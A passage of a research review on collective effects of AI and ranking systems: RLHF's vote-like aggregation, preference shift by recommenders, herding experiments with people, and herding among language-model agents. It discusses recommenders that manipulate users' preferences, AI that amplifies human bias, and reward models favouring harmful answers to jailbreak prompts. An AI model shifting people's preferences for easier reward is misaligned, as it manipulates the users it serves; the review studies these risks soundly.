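| Only what is at least as good as inaction by every preference the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only thing that qualifies |

Each definition has to specify which version of a person is the judge. If it picks one version, the system may gain by creating or preserving that version, or by making another version unhappy. If it requires every version to agree, they may agree only on leaving the person alone.

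These counterexamples do not prove that no better definition exists. Several depend on extreme numbers, and a milder conflict between someone's earlier and later preferences would leave more room for compromise. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count, and AI assistants might do the same.

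### Counting votes and ignoring stakes

Even if people's preferences never changed, a system that serves many people would have to combine those preferences. Suppose a change to a chatbot would make 60% of its users better off by 1 unit each and 40% worse off by 5 units each. The change would win a vote by 60 to 40, but it would leave users worse off by an average of 1.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4).

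Unlike the shortcut, this change is good for most people. But a system makes many such decisions. If each person is in the majority 60% of the time and in the minority 40%, everyone loses 1.4 units per decision on average. Everyone would then have been better off if the system had rejected all the changes.

Developers train chatbots on something close to a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to give every answer a score *u*, and further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The standard formula for fitting the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, is

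P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

This treats the raters as one person who has a single set of scores but tends to choose inconsistently, when in fact raters often disagree because they want different things.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers ranks those answers by their Borda count if the comparisons cover all pairs equally. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

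Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. RLHF will therefore favour B, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count that RLHF inherits.

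B may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last. A more serious problem is that the outcome depends on C. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40, so including an answer that nobody ranks first changes which of the other two wins. In RLHF, the chatbot generates the answers that people compare, and these change during training, whereas the candidates in an election are fixed beforehand.

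The Borda count also ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out. This saves the majority a little time, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

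A better analysis of the same votes would not help. If 60% of people gained 5 and 40% lost 1, the average effect would be a gain of 2.6, but the vote would still be 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by their average value to people from comparisons of this kind alone, however many there are. The ranking by votes does match the ranking by average value if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer. This condition fails when an answer matters enormously to a few people, as the grants do.

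They also found a related effect in reward models trained on real data. Raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the model was not told which. A model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into misbehaving. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so for 4%, though it was useless at judging helpfulness. This experiment mixed two criteria and did not measure disagreement among people, but the difficulty is the same in both cases because the reward model is not given the reasons for raters' choices.

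The impossibility proof assumes that people always pick the option they prefer. Real choices are less consistent, and how consistently people choose shows how much they care, because those who barely care choose almost at random. Suppose each person in the 60/40 example follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who stands to gain 1 unit votes for the change 73% of the time, while someone who stands to lose 5 votes against it 99% of the time. The change then gets only 44% of the vote and loses, as it should. But if people choose more consistently, as they would if all the stakes were doubled, it gets 53% and wins.

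Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much satisfaction this can cost. They define distortion as the best average utility a system could achieve divided by the average it does achieve, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently people choose. With one comparison per person, every training method has a distortion of at least

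(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

for some population. At β = 5, where people pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 more than 99% of the time, the distortion is about 2.5. The users in that population get roughly 40% of the satisfaction they could have had.

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, reaches this limit. Gölz and colleagues find that standard RLHF can do far worse. Developers usually keep a chatbot close to the model it started from, and under that constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In a reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that caps the scores. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) report in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the distortion of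 this version grows only in proportion to β, provided that both answers in each comparison come independently from the starting model. The exponential losses therefore look avoidable, but no method that uses one comparison per person can avoid the basic loss in every population.

Worst cases are a poor guide to typical losses. Brodkey and colleagues studied a milder case, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate the comparisons and check the results. Nash learning, which chose one mix of coffees for everybody, produced higher average satisfaction than serving coffees at random, but it made several groups worse off. The worst-served group would have been 28% more satisfied with the best mix for its own members. The equivalent figure was 12% when coffees were served at random, and 8% with a method that took account of people's age, expertise and other characteristics. Tailoring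 the answers can therefore recover much of the loss when the relevant groups are known, but it doesn't address externalities or prevent each person's tastes from shifting.

The losses are uneven. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares what each person gets from an RLHF-trained system with what they would get from the system that is best on average, and calls the differences "alignment externalities". Some people, like the 60% in the example above, gain from the failure and have little reason to complain about it.

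### Changing tastes, paternalism and considered judgement

People's tastes change all the time, and few would want a system to keep theirs fixed. This objection applies only to the worry about preference shift, not to the other two problems. Krueger and colleagues accept it. They want to remove the incentive to change people without preventing changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues add that people use educational and therapy chatbots because they hope to change.

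The reply shows that change is not harmful in itself, but not that the changes a recommender causes are harmless. Unlike a friend recommending a book, a recommender can choose from millions of items based on how they will affect later clicks. Friends also pull people in many directions, while a system with one target may pull all its users towards whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy. Developers could penalise the system for shifting users' preferences, but they would have to decide how much change is normal.

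Another objection is that the alternative is paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Refusing would override an adult's decision about her own dinner, but complying would make her earlier instruction worthless. A company that sets aside what people ask for substitutes its own judgement, which may be mistaken or self-interested, and a mistake would reach every user at once.

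This objection is strongest against attempts to prevent preference shift, where the dispute is about what is good for the person. It has little force against remedies for externalities. Closing Braess's shortcut protects drivers from one another, and all 4,000 would save 15 minutes, so they would have good reason to vote for the closure. The objection applies only partly to aggregation. Counting the minority's larger losses means accepting what people say about their own interests, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. If strong feelings get extra weight, people have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

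The most constructive response is to train systems on people's considered judgements rather than their first reactions. *RLHS* (2025) tests one way to do this. Raters in ordinary RLHF have to guess how advice will turn out, whereas in RLHS they rate it after the outcome has been simulated. The resulting models served users' underlying interests better than models trained without hindsight.

Hindsight helps with preference shift when people come to regret what they chose, as they often do with clickbait, but not when the shift itself removes the regret. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, may reflect for a long time and conclude that he is glad he learned what he now believes is the truth.

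More careful thought by users could even make aggregation worse if developers still collect their judgments as votes between pairs of answers. People who think harder will probably choose more consistently, which makes it harder to infer from their choices how much they care. Developers would also need to ask how much better one answer is than the other.

Reflection doesn't remove an externality either. A driver who thinks carefully about her route will still take the shortcut, because it is still 5 minutes faster. Her considered judgement would help only if someone asked her which roads should be open to everyone.

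## Experiments with people: laboratories and live platforms

Whether herding on this scale could happen depends on how strongly real people respond to one another and to AI, which experiments can measure. The earliest experiments involved no AI, but they used popularity charts, which are about the simplest optimising systems. A chart puts whatever people choose most at the top, and people then choose from it.

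### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe the Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 visitors, most of them young Americans, could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads and developed separately, so the researchers could compare how the same songs did in each.

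They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent condition. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds listed them from most to least downloaded.

A song's market share, *m*, is its fraction of all the downloads in its world. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for *S* songs is

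*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / (2*S*)

This is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song gets every download. They measured a song's unpredictability by averaging the differences in its share between each pair of worlds. If a song won 10% of downloads in one world, 4% in a second and 1% in a third, the differences would be 6, 9 and 3 points, so its unpredictability would be 6 points. Any two groups differ a little by chance, so the researchers also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves.

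Showing download counts made songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Downloads were more unequal in all sixteen worlds than in the independent group, and songs' shares varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were larger in the second run, where popularity also determined a song's position. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

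The comparison between the two runs is weaker than the comparisons within each, because the runs had different participants. About 36% of participants were female in the first run and 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much. They also expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and conversation between friends.

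### Whether human herds correct themselves

An undeserved hit could be the start of lock-in or a temporary accident. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) gives a simple test in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. If some fraction of people have chosen the worse option, lock-in requires at least the same fraction of the next people to choose it too, so earlier choices can influence people without causing lock-in.

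Suppose that only 15% of people would choose option A if left alone, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If each later group settles halfway between its own taste and the crowd's choices so far, 55% of the second group will choose A. That is far more than 15%, but it lowers A's overall share to 75% if the groups are the same size. The third group then sees a weaker signal, and 45% of it chooses A. The herd gradually dissolves, although everyone in it is strongly influenced.

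Van de Rijt split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and measured how closely the song ranking in each half correlated with the ranking in the independent condition. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order was identical. The benchmark is the correlation for a similar number of downloads by people who saw no counts.

| | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
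| First run, average of eight worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| First run, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Second run, average of eight worlds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Second run, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the exception, a world in the second run, a song that did only moderately well elsewhere stayed ahead of the one that topped every other world. Van de Rijt concludes that self-correction was nearly complete by the end. The first run clearly supports this, but in the second, where the site ranked songs by popularity, a gap of 0.09 remained.

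This is consistent with the original finding, because self-correction restored the order of the songs more than the size of their success. A slightly better song may always beat its rival, but by a little in one world and by a lot in another.

Salganik and Watts tried a harsher test in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. In two worlds, they inverted the chart partway through, giving the most popular song the position and download count of the least popular. Much of the false popularity became real, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. But van de Rijt compared the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse one, and found that its advantage shrank in every pair. Among the later visitors, the song moved from first place to last was already getting more downloads than the song that replaced it, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

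People may escape wrong cascades because they do not reason as the 1992 cascade model assumes. Van de Rijt reanalysed an experiment by Goeree and colleagues in which participants each saw a ball drawn from one of two urns and guessed which urn it came from, knowing everyone's earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next guesses were wrong, and when 64% were wrong, 57% of the next guesses were. A perfect reasoner would have copied a large majority, but many participants trusted their own ball. This lost them money on average but gave later participants fresh evidence.

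Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see where choices would settle, asking 5,068 people to choose between two options on seven questions about subjects such as wallpaper, music and environmental policy. Between 31% and 41% of those who saw no counts of earlier choices chose the less popular option. Others saw fake counts that gave this option about 93% of the choices. About half of the first 100 people chose it, but support then fell, and the other option eventually won on all seven questions.

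The result changed when popularity determined which options people could see. In another version, each participant saw only what two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the program recorded that choice for the participant automatically. With 93% of predecessors on the worse option, 86% of newcomers would get it automatically (0.93²) and only 13% would have a real choice. If *x* is the worse option's share and *a* is the fraction of real choosers who pick it, its expected share among newcomers is

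*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*a*

This is larger than *x* whenever *a* is above one half. On two of the seven questions, 54% and 55% of real choosers picked the worse option, and it locked in. On the other five it did not lock in, but correction would have been slow. At *a* = 0.42, the worse option's share among newcomers would fall only from 93% to 92%, whereas it fell to about half when everyone could see both options.

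The extra condition was extreme, since few real platforms hide alternatives completely. But recommenders decide what people see, so the condition resembles a recommended feed more closely than a list that anyone can scroll through does. Van de Rijt also excluded cases such as bank runs, where an option becomes more valuable as others choose it, and expects lock-in to be possible in those cases.

Visible counts can cause lock-in even without any restriction. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) compares the pull of a bare majority with the pull of a difference in quality. Choices could lock in when the majority's pull was stronger, and corrected themselves when it was weaker. Self-correction is therefore least reliable between options of similar quality, where a mistake usually does the least harm. The danger is greater when one option is much worse but people cannot easily tell.

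### False votes and shared guesses

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested social influence on a live news forum similar to Reddit. They randomly gave each new comment a false upvote, a false downvote or neither. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, of which 4,049 received the upvote and 1,942 the downvote, according to iiab.live's *Social influence bias*.

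MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that when a comment had received a false upvote, the next reader was 32% more likely to upvote it. These comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out. Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not of economics, IT or general news.

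A false upvote might change readers' opinions, or it might attract people who tend to upvote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the researchers found little evidence of the second explanation. The share of upvotes rose within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

The forum's users did not correct inflated ratings the way they corrected deflated ones. Perhaps they see an unfair downvote as an injustice and an undeserved upvote as harmless. Watts, who did not take part in the study, told MIT News that the asymmetry might reflect a generally friendly culture on this one site.

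In the third experiment, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*) put 144 students in groups of 12 and paid them for accurate answers to six numerical questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average guess, everyone's guesses or nothing, depending on the condition.

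The results follow from an identity that applies to any set of guesses:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

Here each error is a squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the guesses. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, so the collective error is 25, the diversity is 625 and the average individual error is 650. If both then see the average and switch to 105, the average individual error falls to 25. The group's answer is no better, but an outsider would now see two people agreeing on a wrong number instead of two guesses on either side of the truth.

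Similarly, sharing information in the experiment greatly reduced diversity without significantly reducing collective error. It pushed the truth towards the edge of the group's guesses, by about one person on each side, and made students more confident. By the identity, it must also have made the typical student more accurate. The loss mainly affected anyone who wanted to use the group as a source of independent opinions, as a system that learns from its users does.

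The method of averaging also mattered. Switzerland's true population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses raised the students' mean to 2,644. A geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values, gave 132. Lorenz and colleagues showed students the ordinary mean, which happened to help slightly because most guesses were too low and the inflated average pulled them up. On questions where people tend to guess too high, the same feedback would have made the group less accurate.

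The experiment used difficult questions, and the harm was smaller on the easier ones. A modelling study, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), reproduces the results and argues that whether influence helps or harms depends on how accurate and diverse the group is to begin with.

### Learning an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether an AI trained on people's judgements can pass their errors back to them in a stronger form.

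1. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone and chose "more sad" 50% of the time. They then did it alongside the AI, giving an answer before seeing the AI's and deciding whether to change it. By the last block of trials, their first answers were "more sad" 61% of the time.

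These people were not simply copying, because they gave their first answers before the AI gave its own. They had learned its bias.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% of the labels switched, its bias was 3%. When they trained it on random labels, of which 53% were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. This was the best strategy, since it was right 53% of the time and the labels had no other pattern to learn. When people's choices are noisy, a system rewarded for predicting them can therefore pick the option favoured by a slight majority every time.

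Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the AI, and the bias did not grow. The second group chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and the third group did not become more biased after seeing the second group's answers. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person.

Part of this difference came from the label. Participants' bias rose only to 55% when they thought the AI was a person, and it rose to the same level when they thought other people's answers came from an AI. An AI's reputation can therefore give human errors more influence. In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, this would raise users' trust in the AI, though the experiment does not measure trust in the same units.

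The chain ran only once, and nobody retrained the AI on the people it had influenced, so the experiment shows each step in a feedback loop but not whether the bias would keep growing. The face task was also unusually ambiguous. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, with help from an algorithm that overestimated it by about 25 percentage points. Their own estimates rose by only 2 points, about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up where people used only the biased algorithm, their bias reached 5 points.

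In the same task, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, so the mechanism that spreads errors also spreads good judgement. But people could not tell how much the biased algorithm had affected them. They reported that the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants who saw these pictures became more likely to choose a white man when asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not.

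### Groups that mix people and AI

Sharing a task with AI can also make a group's ideas less varied. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) describes a game in which players guess words and are scored on how close they get to a target. On average, 86% of the words guessed in a game were different when people played alone, compared with 58% in mixed groups of people and AI and 37% in groups of AI alone.

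Guesses naturally become more alike as players approach the target, so variety is not valuable in itself here. But the AI groups kept guessing similar words even though their scores stayed low, which suggests that they were stuck. Adding people restored some exploration.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues asked 879 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o to elaborate on stories. They placed the participants in 25-position grid networks that were all human, all AI or an equal mix. The AI networks produced more varied stories at first, but the mixed networks overtook them in later rounds, a reversal that a one-round experiment would have missed.

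Results in the wider literature are also mixed. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites one study that found generative AI makes individuals more creative but their combined output less diverse. It also cites a study by Shirado and Christakis, which found that software agents that behave slightly randomly can help groups of people coordinate. An AI's effect on a group seems to depend partly on whether it adds or removes variation.

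### Switching a feed on and off

Laboratory tasks last minutes and use questions that few people care about. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied real political opinions over seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They paid active American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts for each user, or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. They assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

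About three quarters of participants had already been using the algorithmic feed. The experiment therefore tested both the effect of switching the algorithm off among these participants and the effect of switching it on among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed.

Switching it on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The effects on individual questions were as follows.

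| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities matching those of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on how much they disliked the other side. These attitudes may be too firmly held to change in seven weeks. But Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X, in which re-ranking posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents changed how people felt about the other party.

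Switching the algorithm off changed none of the political opinions, probably because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched it on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off does not undo these follows, so the accounts' posts also appear in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

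This helps to explain an earlier result that seemed to show that feed algorithms had no political influence. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The change reduced engagement and altered the political content people saw, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. The Meta experiment tested only switching the algorithm off, and doing the same on X had no effect either.

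They do not show that Facebook's algorithm changed opinions when users first encountered it. It may never have done so, since Facebook and X have different content and owners. People who had chosen X's chronological feed may also have been unusually responsive to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but they could not rule out traits such as a desire for control.

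The X experiment is good evidence that a ranking system can shift many people's opinions in the same direction, and that removing it may not reverse the shift, but it is weaker evidence about why this happens. The algorithm favoured popular posts, and those it showed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. It also favoured activists over news organisations, whose share of posts fell from 27% to 11%. The experiment cannot show whether this was a by-product of maximising engagement or a deliberate choice by the company. A change in political opinion is also not a collective harm in itself.

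### Why trials of individuals can miss effects on a population

A trial like the one on X compares people in the same society who use different feeds. It measures the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same, which differs from a platform changing the feed for everyone.

Suppose a feed directly moves each user's opinion by 0.12 standard deviations, and people also move by half of any change in the average opinion around them, a fraction invented for illustration. A trial that changed the feeds of a few thousand people among millions of users would barely affect the average, so it would measure 0.12. If everyone's feed changed, the first shift of 0.12 would cause another of 0.06, then 0.03 and so on, for a total of 0.24. If people instead pushed back by half of any change, as some readers pushed back against false downvotes, the total would be only 0.08. A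 trial of individuals can therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect on a population.

The comparison group is not fully isolated either. Politicians and activists may write posts to suit the algorithm, and people on a chronological feed read those posts too. A trial cannot detect an influence that reaches both groups equally.

Averages can also hide herding. Suppose a song would win 6% of downloads if people chose independently. If visible download counts raise its share to 10% in four worlds and lower it to 2% in the other four, their average effect is zero, even though every world is 4 points away from what its members would have chosen alone. Salganik and colleagues could see such differences because they had created separate worlds, which is also why they needed more than 14,000 people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and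 colleagues, 2026) has since repeated the design with language models, which are much easier to obtain in large numbers than human participants. A live platform is a single world, so to detect this kind of effect its owner would have to run different algorithms in communities that have little contact with one another, and compare the communities rather than their members.

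## Experiments with populations of language models

When a language model takes the place of a participant in an experiment, researchers call it an agent. Each agent receives its own instructions and makes its own choices, though thousands may run on the same model. Experiments with agents can be a cheap substitute for experiments with people. The behaviour of agents also matters in itself, because people now use them to write code, book appointments and place orders, and those agents respond to one another.

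Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other. Most models herded more than people do when recommending songs, but agents trading shares hardly herded at all, even when herding would have been profitable.

### A Music Lab for machines

Hashemi and colleagues ran their version of the Music Lab with 13 models and 168,480 agents. They used 48 songs newly generated by software, so that no model could have seen them in training, and gave the agents titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent looked at all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The program updated the counts before the next agent took its turn.

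Every model had 17 separate worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the songs in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds, agents saw the counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

The main measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares songs' market shares in an influenced world with their shares in the independent one. If *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share with influence and *q*ᵢ is its share without, then

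*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the two sets of shares are identical, and it grows faster than the shares move. Suppose two songs would each get half the recommendations without influence. If influence makes the split 60/40, the divergence is 0.02. If it makes the split 90/10, the shares have moved four times as far, but the divergence is 0.37, about 18 times as large.

Averaged over the models, divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Because divergence grows faster than the shares move, nine times the divergence probably means that shares moved about three times as far. The models differed greatly. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people had, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as much.

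Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, herded much less than other models. The table shows how closely songs' final popularity correlated with the population's independent taste and with the choices of the first 30 participants. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Independent taste, weak influence | Independent taste, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
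|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted everyone else's almost perfectly (0.998), while independent taste barely predicted them (0.118). Reasoning models, however, stayed closer to their independent taste under strong influence than people did. The evidence that machines herd more than people is therefore strong for the weaker models tested and less clear for the stronger ones. Across all 13 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index diverged less, though this trend was only borderline statistically significant under weak influence.

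The agents' herds also did not reliably correct themselves, whereas people's herds had done so in almost every world by van de Rijt's test. The agents' later recommendations moved towards their independent ranking in some worlds and away from it in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Even the models that herded least did not consistently self-correct, although a population that stays close to its independent ranking has little to correct. Hashemi and colleagues say correction might still happen in a run of more than 720 agents.

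The human figures serve as a rough benchmark because the two experiments differed. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked, and under weak influence they saw a grid instead of a list. Measuring how much of the gap comes from these differences would require a new experiment in which people do exactly what the agents did. The gap may also be larger than measured, because people tend to pick items near the top of a list regardless of popularity, and most of the models did not. Some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may come from this habit.

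Comparisons between models are safer because all of them did the same task, but the results still depended on how many songs the agents could examine. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, divergence under strong influence fell in every model, by more than a third on average. An agent choosing from unfamiliar titles has little information except the counts, so some of the herding came from the four-song limit.

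### Traders that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested four language models in an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. A share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, either white, which suggests the share is worth 100, or blue, which suggests 0. Before seeing the signal, each trader states what they would do for each colour, so the researchers can see directly whether the signal affects the decision.

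A trader follows the signal by buying on white and selling on blue. Whether that is wise depends on the price. The experiment had three versions.

1. *The price adjusts fully.* After two purchases, the price rises from 50 to 84.5. A trader with a white signal should now value the share at 92.7 and one with a blue signal at 70, so it still pays to buy on white and sell on blue. This is true after any sequence of trades, and herding never pays.
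2. *The price adjusts slowly.* The market maker, who sets the price, thinks it likely that the traders know nothing. After two purchases the price is only about 58, while even a trader with a blue signal should value the share at about 69. It now pays to buy regardless of the signal.
3. *The price stays at 50.* This is the 1992 cascade model. After two purchases, a trader with a blue signal should value the share at 70 and buy.

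The table shows how often traders followed their signal in both directions. The professionals did not take part in the third version.

| | Professionals | Average of models | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | Llama 3 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% | 37% | 71% | 98% | 38% |
| Price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Price stays at 50 | – | over 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

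The gap is large and consistent when the price adjusts slowly. When the price adjusts fully, the average is 61%, but two models followed their signals less often than the professionals did. These two usually traded on one colour and did nothing on the other, and they did not copy anyone.

In these runs, no model ever followed the crowd, partly because the models failed to learn from other traders' decisions. The models explained each of their own decisions, and in nearly two thirds of the explanations they valued the share from the signal alone, at 70 for white or 30 for blue, as if nobody else had traded. In one session, other traders' sales had pushed the price down to 15.5, and an agent chose to buy even on a blue signal because 30 is more than 15.5. But the low price already reflected the other traders' evidence, and a blue signal added to that evidence made the share worth only about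 7. Going against the crowd in this way is never the best choice when the price adjusts fully, but the models did it in 9% of their decisions under that condition.

Hansen and Lee call following one's private signal "rational", but when the price adjusted slowly, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions. The models lost money by missing these chances, but they helped the group, because each trade based on a private signal gives later traders new evidence. This benefit to later traders is the reverse of Banerjee's herd externality.

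The models did herd under two conditions. In one set of runs, the instructions stated when following the herd was the best choice. With a slowly adjusting price, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, out of the 82% in which it was optimal, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. Nova Pro still never herded. A bank that adapts a model for trading would probably also make it more likely to herd when herding is profitable, since the bank wants profits.

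In the other condition, the colours reversed the usual convention, with red meaning good news and green meaning bad. Llama 3 then sometimes bought or sold with the crowd regardless of its own signal. Its explanations show that it had understood the rule but still treated green as encouraging. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved much as before. Models that seem immune to herding can therefore start to herd when their own evidence becomes confusing.

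### Why the music agents herded and the traders did not

The traders probably herded less because of their task, not because they ran on better models. Their models were older than many of those in the music experiment, where more capable models generally herded less. If capability were the main difference, the traders should have herded more.

In the third version of Hansen and Lee's experiment, the price was fixed at 50 and copying was often profitable, yet the models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. Adjusting prices, which remove the reward for copying, therefore cannot explain why the models rarely copied.

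The traders also had a clear payoff, whereas no song recommendation is right or wrong, but the evidence that this difference mattered is only partial. The traders behaved much the same whether the experimental currency was worthless or each unit was worth a million pounds, so the size of the reward made little difference. But the rule for calculating the reward stayed the same. Most of the models did the calculation, so the rule may have mattered more than the money.

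The models could do the calculation because they knew exactly how reliable their evidence was. An agent can calculate a price from a signal that is right 70% of the time. When it has only a song title and a taste for folk music, it can't do this, and the counts it sees are the most precise information it has. Neither experiment varied how well agents knew the quality of their own evidence, but other findings fit this explanation, including Llama 3's herding when the colours were reversed. Hashemi and colleagues also cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which models were more likely to conform to other agents' answers when they were uncertain of their own.

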